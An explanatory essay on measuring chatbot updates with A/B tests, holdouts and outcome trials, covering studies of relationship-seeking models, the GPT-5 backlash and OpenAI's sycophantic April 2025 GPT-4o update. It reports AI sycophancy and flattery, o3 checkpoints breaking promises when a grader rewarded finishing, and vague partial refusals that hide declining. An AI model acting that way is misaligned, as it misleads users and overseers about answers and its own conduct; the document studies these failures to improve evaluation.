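For sessions per user, the ratio of standard deviation to mean grows during the test, because after four weeks regular users have many sessions while people who joined yesterday have one. Suppose the mean triples from 2.5 to 7.5 sessions, the standard deviation rises from 3 to 11.7, and the number of users grows by 69%. The ratio then rises by 30%, from 1.2 to 1.56. The square root of the number of users also rises by 30%, so the confidence interval stays the same width relative to the mean. In Bing's data, this width changed by less than 10% over 31 days.

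A long-run holdout continues the comparison after launch. The developer gives the new model to most users but keeps a random few per cent on the old one for, say, three months. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* notes that such a test relies on the assumption that metrics observed late in the test represent the long-term effect. The assumption fails if dissatisfied users leave and the developer averages over those who remain, or if people open a second account to get around their assignment.

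Holdouts are more awkward for chatbots than for websites. People in the holdout will read about the new model and may switch to a competitor's similar model, which makes the new model look better than it is. If the developer updates the new model every few weeks, the holdout measures the combined effect of all the updates. If the developer releases a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, no version lasts long enough to have a long-term effect of its own. The developer also shouldn't keep anyone on a model with a known safety fault just to finish an experiment.

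### Relationship-seeking AI over four weeks

Novelty might fade more slowly with conversational AI than with websites. A changed button surprises people once, but a chatbot produces new text every time, and people may take many conversations to tire of a habit such as constant warmth.

The best evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census, to five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that were more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, expressed emotion and claimed personal experiences, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers made the versions by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activations that strengthens or weakens a trait. Participants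 talked to their version about either emotional topics or politics for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

After each conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. About half of the lost lead was therefore a novelty effect, and the other half looks like a primacy effect.

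This is much slower than the five-day decay in the worked example. At the published rates, the lead would have averaged about 10 points over the first five sessions, so a seven-day test like Meta's would have missed nearly all the change. Dropping the first week would have given an average of about 7 points, still well above the final 4. The researchers estimated the changes as straight lines, so the study doesn't show whether the lead would have levelled off or disappeared in the second month.

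By contrast, the warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones (the difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3), and this did not change significantly over the month. A win rate based on which reply is more engaging, as in Meta's annotation, may therefore be more vulnerable to novelty than one based on which is more useful. Emotional conversations also lost 0.28 points of helpfulness per session relative to conversations about politics.

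People became more attached to the warm versions while enjoying them less. They reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and more interest in AI companionship in the future. Their sadness rose over the month with every version, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so some of that rise may reflect the end of the study. But if attachment makes people return, visits could stay high after the enjoyment has faded, and an experimenter who tracked only visits in a holdout would count this as a lasting gain.

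Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. Both trends are noisy, so some people would fit this pattern by chance, and comparing versions is more informative than the overall percentage. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. Comparing warm versions in emotional conversations with cold versions in political conversations, it was one more for every 11.

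The study found no benefit to wellbeing. The warm versions' effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out large effects in either direction over a month. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

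Participants had to talk to the model every weekday, so the study can't show who would have stopped. In a real product, the people who tired of the warm version fastest might have left. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones, and a more capable one might stay interesting for longer.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied whether people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and what kind of conversations they had. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

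OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* linked brief use of voice to better wellbeing and long daily use to worse wellbeing. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence. The revised paper, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the earlier findings are no longer good evidence that different versions of the chatbot affect people differently.

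Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But nobody assigned them to heavier use, and people may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely.

The lack of significant effects is also weaker evidence than the corresponding result from Kirk and colleagues. If the three text and voice groups were equal in size, each had about 327 people. Without adjusting for people's starting scores, a comparison of two groups that size has 80% power only for differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Smaller effects could easily have gone undetected, and OpenAI and MIT Media Lab acknowledge that some changes may take longer than four weeks to appear.

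### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Their reaction could have been a primacy effect, in which people disliked an unfamiliar model they would have come to accept, or the change could have been a lasting loss for them.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment. Complaints about work or other tasks might fade, since a designer whose prompts no longer work can usually write new ones, but someone who has lost what they regard as a friend may not adjust in the same way. The posts came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they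 describe the protest well but not the wider user base, and they can't show what people thought a month later.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covered a longer period, using Reddit posts. After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. Posts about OpenAI had been getting more negative for years, but only by about 0.12 points a week, or under 2 points in fifteen weeks. Sentiment partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mainly because complaints about GPT-5 subsided rather than because enthusiasm grew.

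That recovery is consistent with users adjusting, but it has several other possible explanations. GPT-5.1 was a different model. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, and according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, it also promised higher usage limits and a label showing which model had answered. Angry users may have left or grown tired of posting. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts from before and after each release rather than following the same people over time.

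It is also unclear which change people disliked. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) linked the anger to the system that chose a model for each question. Lai found that losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the protesters' claim that the newer models were colder and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. A person may object to being forced to switch even if they would have preferred GPT-5 in a blind comparison.

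OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that users protested again. Many of them had probably kept using GPT-4o during the six months since GPT-5's release, so their reaction is evidence of a lasting attachment to GPT-4o. It doesn't show how people feel after six months with GPT-5.

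Usage data from after August would not settle the question either, because people could choose between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Suppose 80% of GPT-5's users rate it 70 out of 100 and the other 20% rate it 20, for an average of 60. If that 20% go back to GPT-4o, GPT-5's average rises to 70. The rise looks like a primacy effect wearing off, even though no user's rating has changed.

To separate the explanations, OpenAI would have needed to keep a random group of existing users on GPT-4o for about three months while others moved to GPT-5, and to count everyone assigned, including those who left. It would also have needed to randomly assign new users to the two models.

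| Explanation | GPT-5's disadvantage among existing users after three months | GPT-5's disadvantage among new users |
|---|---|---|
| Users were adjusting | Mostly gone | None |
| GPT-5 suited people less well | Still there | Present |
| Users missed GPT-4o in particular | Probably still there | None at first |

Data from new users alone can't separate the first explanation from the third, and data from existing users alone can't separate the second from the third. A third randomly assigned group, which gets GPT-5 by default but can still choose GPT-4o, would show how much of the reaction came from losing the choice.

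Even a lasting fall in use might partly reflect an intended improvement. OpenAI had described less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so some people may have used the new model less for that reason.

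## Testing whether preferred answers benefit users

A preference gain can be measured precisely and last for months without benefiting users. If people like a model that agrees with their mistakes, a careful test will accurately measure how much they like it. To find out whether the preferred answers are also better for people, a developer has to measure the benefit separately, at least some of the time.

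### The surrogate condition

A surrogate is a quickly measured outcome used in place of a slower, more important one. Medical researchers often use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, because a trial that waits for strokes can take years. A preference score is a surrogate when a developer cites it as evidence that a model gives more accurate answers or better advice.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set out when a surrogate can replace the real outcome. They wanted to know when language models can stand in for the human participants in an experiment, but their main condition, the Prentice criterion, applies to preference scores too:

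Y ⊥ W | X, S.

Here W is the model a user got, S is the preference score, Y is the outcome that matters, and X is whatever the team knew beforehand about the user and the prompt. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once we know the preference score, knowing which model was used should not help us predict the outcome. If two similar users give their answers the same score, the answers should on average benefit them equally, whichever model wrote them.

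A correlation between preference and benefit does not establish that preferred answers benefit users. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to the answers they like, and experts later check all the answers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that users like | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy of liked answers | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy of other answers | 50% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 64% |

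With either model, the answers people like are more accurate than the rest. Someone who had studied only the old model would expect the new one's accuracy to rise to 71%. It falls to 64% because the new model's liked answers are less likely to be right than the old model's, which could happen if training had made its wrong answers more appealing. Meta found that users who left more hearts were more likely to stay, but for the same reason, this does not show that a model trained to get hearts would keep more users.

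The loss can also be confined to certain prompts. Suppose the user is mistaken about something in 30% of prompts, and the new model agrees with the mistake more often. It wins 60% of comparisons on those prompts and 50% elsewhere, so its overall win rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%. If accuracy on those prompts falls from 70% to 50% and doesn't change elsewhere, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. With 100,000 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the win rate would run from 52.7% to 53.3%, which would be very strong evidence that people prefer the less accurate model.

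In this example, the harm is much easier to detect than the preference. For 80% power, a test needs about 2,200 comparisons to detect a 53% win rate, but only about 90 prompts per model to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 50%. The team only has to write prompts in which the user is mistaken and check the answers.

### Flattery in personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both approval and its side effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict that they had behaved badly. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that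 either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

The table gives the effect of the flattering replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
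| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies higher and were keener to use the same source again, but they were also less willing to apologise or put things right after reading them. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

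The second experiment also illustrates how ratings can change independently of a reply's effect on the reader. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the replies were the same. Participants rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher, but the stated author made no significant difference to whether they thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Flattery, by contrast, both raised the ratings and changed people's judgement a lot.

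The experiments are weaker evidence about how much harm flattery does, because they compared flattering replies with replies at the opposite extreme. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the critical version in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Harsh criticism may therefore explain some of the difference, by making people too contrite. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and a person who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologise. All three experiments also measured people's intentions just after they read the replies, not what they later did.

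### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values, a risk they call disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which involves false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

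The researchers analysed over 500,000 interactions that users had rated and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't show that users liked the risky behaviour, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to take their side in an argument may be easier to please than someone who asks it to fix a bug.

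The ratings are more informative where a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Conversations in which users regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, for example to a former partner, got far fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average, and most of those users still held the beliefs. Users can mark an answer down once they realize it was a mistake, but many never realize it.

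Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit them, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the highest-scoring one. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. Training on this reward model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it wouldn't have fixed it either.

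User approval can also fail to reflect the interests of people outside the conversation. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated 3,840 replies to requests, each with an assigned motive. They preferred full compliance even when the motive was malicious. They were playing a role, so this is weak evidence about real criminals, but it suggests that a model could gain approval by helping with harmful requests. The way of declining that participants reacted to best was a vague, partial answer that never mentioned declining, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice that anything was missing, which is a poor reason for an honest developer to adopt it.

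### Following advice and feeling better

Following advice shows stronger approval than a thumbs-up, because someone who follows it must think it worth trying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether following AI advice is associated with any benefit (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The institute randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a personal problem with health, careers or relationships. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

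By then, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even for the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. But the problem group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's. Its combined score was 0.09 points lower just after the conversation, and at the second survey the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

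On a five-point scale of how the advice affected their feelings, people who followed it gave ratings about one point higher than people who didn't, and their well-being had improved more. But people in the hobby group who followed their suggestions showed the same differences, so these differences alone don't show that the advice was effective. Perhaps people who act on suggestions were already more motivated, or more inclined to report that things had gone well.

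The advice in the trial may still have been useful, since a single conversation could help someone prepare for a job interview without changing a broad measure of well-being. The trial also compared the advice with another chat, so the result could mean that both conversations helped a little or that neither did. In a trial of much longer use, Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a model people enjoyed more did not improve their emotional or social health.

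### Developers' speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' judgement of AI tools with measured task times. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first listed the tasks, and the researchers then randomly chose which ones allowed the use of AI.

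For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed the time had fallen to 80 minutes. The measured time was 119 minutes. The interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but even its lower end is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made.

Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) found that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour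 to $50, which may have put people off.

The two trials therefore support different views of users' judgement. In early 2025, developers were confident about a benefit that didn't exist. A year later, they were so reluctant to work without AI that it spoiled the experiment, but their reluctance probably reflected a real benefit.

Even if users judge accurately how much faster AI makes them, speed may not reflect the value of their work. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. For example, someone can use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but that nobody much needs. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. METR could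 see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the rise.

### Training on a grader's approval

The relationship between score and benefit can change during a model's training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

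They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then attempted a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the grader was said to reward finishing and 24% when it was said to reward honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively.

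The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. If the grader had rewarded honesty, the late version would have looked more honest than the early one, and the test would not have shown how it would behave with a different grader.

This experiment was on automatic graders, so it is only indirect evidence about chat models that learn from people's votes, but it gives reason to doubt that a link between scores and benefits will survive further training. Persson and colleagues use the term "comparability" for the assumption that such a link carries over from one set of data to another. A surrogate must satisfy both this assumption and the Prentice criterion.

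### The case for trusting users

Critics of preference scores can be too quick to assume that someone else can judge an answer better than the user. Users know what they have already tried, how much time they have and why they asked, and an expert who reads the transcript usually doesn't. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), based on interviews with young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, describes a man whose therapist kept giving him advice and asking whether he had tried it. He found this frustrating and valued companions that simply listened, whereas an expert who scored the conversations for practical advice would have preferred the therapist.

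Another participant said an answer had helped with difficult feelings, but couldn't tell whether it was right or "just the answer I wanted to hear". Researchers can reasonably believe this person about the feelings and use other evidence to judge whether the answer was right.

Users also often prefer better answers. In the UK trial, giving GPT-4o personal information about users made them somewhat more likely to follow its advice and slightly improved their later well-being. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification, so they don't simply accept whatever it says.

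Experts may like the same things as everyone else. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit, and ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. Users who missed GPT-4o therefore shared their preference for its advice with experts. However, the experts were also judging how the advice read, and nobody measured what happened to people who followed it.

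There is also a moral objection to overruling users. A developer that decides people ought to apologise more, and trains a model to press them to, is imposing its values on their relationships. Sharma and colleagues accept this point, arguing that an AI can disempower users by substituting other values for theirs, even when this is well meant, and that deferring to someone else's judgement isn't always a problem.

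When users and experts disagree about an answer, which side is right depends on what the answer is for. Whether code runs or a date is correct doesn't depend on what anyone prefers, so a developer should check it directly. For a poem or a choice of tone, the user's enjoyment is most of the benefit, and an expert who disagrees isn't measuring anything more important. Advice about a career or a relationship is harder to judge, because its effects may take months to appear and neither the user nor an expert can foresee them.

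Most answers contain more than one of these elements. If a patient asks a model about two treatments, a doctor can check whether it described the risks correctly, but the patient, not the doctor, should choose the treatment, because the choice depends on how much pain the patient thinks an extra year of life is worth. The patient's vote for an answer should not be used to test whether its facts are right.

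### Delayed and informed ratings

The simplest improvement is to ask users again later, when they have had time to act on an answer. This still relies on users' judgement but gives them more to base it on. In the UK trial, researchers asked people two to three weeks later whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

A delayed rating only helps if people find out what they got wrong. In the earlier example, the new model won 60% of comparisons when the user was mistaken. Suppose users who later discover their mistake would choose the new model only 30% of the time. If half of them discover it, the win rate on those prompts falls to 45%, and the overall win rate falls from 53% to 48.5%. If only a fifth discover it, the new model still wins 51.2% overall. It would therefore help for developers to ask users what happened afterwards, as well as whether they are still satisfied.

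Someone else has to check for mistakes that users won't discover, and these judges need enough time to run the code or read the sources. RedNote's second group of annotators saw the sources behind each answer, which gave them part of what such judges need.

The developer can then show the user what the judges found and ask for another vote, which would be an informed rating. The plant owner in RedNote's example would learn that one of the treatments wouldn't work, but could still prefer the friendlier answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like flattery less once they recognize it, and an informed rating would be a good way to test this. It also largely addresses the concern about paternalism, because the judges supply facts and the user still chooses.

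### Outcome trials

The most direct evidence comes from randomly assigning people to models and measuring the effects on them. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. The trial recorded what participants ate with a food-logging app and tracked their mood with a weekly questionnaire. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app designed to improve well-being. The app made people feel slightly calmer, by 0.04 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how energetic they felt.

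Detecting effects this small takes very large trials. A trial that doesn't adjust for people's starting scores needs about 9,800 people per arm for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Two versions of a general chatbot will often differ by less than that. A developer with millions of users could recruit enough people, but it would be more sensible to run such trials occasionally, on large changes, than before every release.

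Who agrees to take part also matters. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) asked 625 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and found the benefits named in its title. But it recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to abstain. Those who value AI most would have asked for more, just as the keenest developers avoided METR's follow-up. The study is good evidence that some people are better off with a break from AI, but it can't show whether one model is better for them than another.

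### Calibrating preference scores

Outcome data costs more to collect than preference data, so it makes sense to collect a small amount and use it to interpret the preference data. A team can take a random sample of conversations, check the outcomes, and calculate the average outcome for each preference score and type of prompt. Persson and colleagues call this a calibration function. In the table of liked answers, the old model's function gives a liked answer an 80% chance of being accurate and any other answer a 50% chance. If the function held for later models, each 10-point rise in the share of liked answers would mean a 3-point rise in accuracy.

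Persson and colleagues tried to recover the results of headline tests on the website Upworthy from a language model's responses. The raw responses showed only 39% of the effect that the headlines had on people, and calibration closed the gap. The researchers also show that random variation in a surrogate can weaken it, and that averaging several responses helps. A single vote is similarly noisy, so a team should probably collect several votes on each answer in the sample.

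The team can test the surrogate condition by checking whether the function predicts accuracy equally well for both models. It predicts an accuracy of 71% for the new model in the table. If experts check 1,000 of that model's answers and find that 64% are accurate, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error is about 1.5 points. The preference score has then failed as a surrogate for accuracy, and the team should use the experts' figure.

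A good result for one model might not hold for the next, which may have learned new ways to please people. Persson and colleagues conclude that past data can't fully verify a surrogate for a new change. Each checked sample therefore has to include answers from the new model.

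## Deciding on a release when the evidence conflicts: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had a new version of GPT-4o that users liked in an A/B test but that some of its expert testers thought was slightly off. OpenAI released the model and began withdrawing it four days later. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake and journalists interviewed people involved.

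### How OpenAI chose the update

When OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model, it often tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests of these, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

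HH also went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The two accounts of what these testers said differ. OpenAI says some thought the model felt slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because it is much easier to test for a specific problem than for a general sense that something is off.

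None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but decided that the good scores and users' approval outweighed them.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" was told that the idea had potential. OpenAI later said the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

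The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, a late March model called GG, was also too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Which checks could have caught the fault

OpenAI has not published the size of the preference gain, the number of users in the test or how long it ran. We can therefore only infer what the checks would have found.

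OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had partly trained the model to be liked. This would explain the gain more simply than a logging fault or an uneven split of users. Either of those could have exaggerated the gain, but nothing suggests that the comparison was unfair.

A larger test would probably not have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked HH. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a test on 0.1% of them would have had 500,000 users. With half in each arm and a return rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 0.3 percentage points.

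The winner's curse would also be small in a test of that size. But choosing the most popular candidate can select for flattery, and more data does not reduce this effect. Suppose five candidates vary independently in usefulness and in flattery, and both matter equally to users. On average, the most popular one will be about 0.8 standard deviations above a typical candidate in both usefulness and flattery. Selecting a model by users' approval can therefore add to any sycophancy that came from training on their approval.

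A sycophancy guardrail probably would have caught the fault. Some testers sensed a problem before the release and many users saw it within days, so it can't have been subtle. If GG had flattered the user on 20% of test prompts and HH on 35%, about 135 prompts per model would have given 80% power to detect the difference. But the prompts would have needed to invite praise and emotional validation, because a test that only checked whether the model agreed with factual mistakes could have missed much of the problem. Comparing HH only with GG would have made GG's own flattery the baseline. Also comparing HH with a version from before March would have avoided this.

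A longer test might not have helped. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may well tire of flattery, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues they became more attached to warm models even as they enjoyed them less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe some ChatGPT users who came back every day for hours. In a month-long test judged by return visits, HH might have looked just as good or better.

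One possible reason the public objected so quickly to a model that test users had liked is that each test user saw only their own conversations. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may think the plan deserves it, until they see the model give the same praise to a plan for a soggy cereal café. An average can also hide a minority's strong dislike. If 2% of users hated the model and the rest liked it slightly more than the old one, the average could easily rise, even though 2% of ChatGPT's users was 10 million people.

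Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. A developer could test for this by asking outsiders to judge some of the same pairs of answers, from users who agree to share them. If the new model wins among the users but not among the outsiders, flattery is a likely reason, though the difference could also arise because outsiders know less about what the users needed.

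### Changes that looked good separately

The update combined several changes, including the new feedback signal, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.4 points. If a team adds any one of them, the frank answer still leads by 0.6, but if it adds all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to encourage flattery. A team that tested each change on its own would have found little wrong. Real training is less abrupt. Memory and fresher data are not reward signals, but they could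 still push a model in the same direction.

OpenAI did test the combined model, since HH went through the offline tests and the A/B test, but it did not test that model for this side effect. A team should therefore rerun every guardrail on the exact model it plans to release, even if each component has already passed. It does not have to test every combination, which would take 1,024 models for ten changes. If the final model fails, the team can retrain it ten times, leaving out one change each time. In the three-signal example, leaving out any one signal would restore the frank answer's lead, so the team would learn that the signals caused the failure together.

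The cause of the model's sycophancy remains unproven. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked, and Lambert also thinks the model probably over-optimised the thumbs-up signal. Testing versions of the model that each left out one change could settle the question, but OpenAI has not published such results. Whatever the cause, a sycophancy test on the final model would have been useful.

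Memory makes such a test harder to design. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss those cases, so some test users need realistic histories. Lambert points out that no set of invented users can cover everyone.

### Why return visits gave no protection

Bing used sessions per user to avoid rewarding bad search results, but users returned more often to HH, the faulty model. A guardrail metric works only if the fault makes it worse, and flattery probably increased return visits because people enjoy being praised.

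OpenAI continued to use the metric. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and that OpenAI was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by year's end.

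A fall in return visits would be a good reason to hesitate over a release, but a rise is weak evidence about whether the model is honest with people. A developer could learn more by looking at what people come back for. A rise in visits from people with new tasks would be encouraging. If the whole increase came from people returning to long conversations about themselves, the developer should read a sample of those conversations, with permission, before treating the increase as a good sign.

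### When experts object

At OpenAI, the experts' doubts were justified and the experiment was misleading. In other cases, online experiments have often proved experts wrong, as with the Amazon executive who opposed shopping-cart recommendations.

An experiment can show that an expert is wrong only about something it tests, so these cases conflict less than they seem to. The Amazon executive predicted what shoppers would do, which an A/B test could check directly. OpenAI's A/B test did not measure the model behavior that its testers described, and users' approval could not show that the testers were wrong, because people often like being flattered.

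One case also doesn't show that testers are usually right. HH became famous because it went badly, and nobody has published how often OpenAI's testers disliked a model that turned out to be fine. Lambert notes that new models often seem weird in ways that are hard to describe precisely.

When an expert tester objects to a model, a sensible compromise is to hold the release until the team has measured the suspected problem. Suppose 10% of release candidates have a serious fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty ones and 20% of the others. Then 28% of the candidates they object to are faulty, which is too low to justify cancelling every such release but too high to ignore. Suppose the team then gives those candidates a test that 90% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones fail. A candidate that fails has an 88% chance of being faulty, and one that passes has a 4% chance.

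This rule is hardest to apply to vague objections, because a team can't write a test for "slightly off". To check whether the testers are responding to something real, the team can show them unlabelled pairs of answers, one from the old model and one from the new, and ask which seems off. A tester who was only guessing would pick the new model in at least 15 of 20 pairs about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a score that high. The tester can then go through the pairs and try to say what the difference is.

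This might have taken only a few days in April 2025. If the testers had already named sycophancy, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the team could have skipped the blind comparison. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests, and Anthropic had been running them since 2022.

Holding releases whenever testers object would bring development to a halt if testers object to almost everything. A team can limit the delays by asking for examples with each objection and setting a deadline for the measurement. It should also record how often objections prove correct, to learn how much weight to give them. For a routine personality update, though, a week's delay does little harm compared with giving a faulty model to 500 million people.

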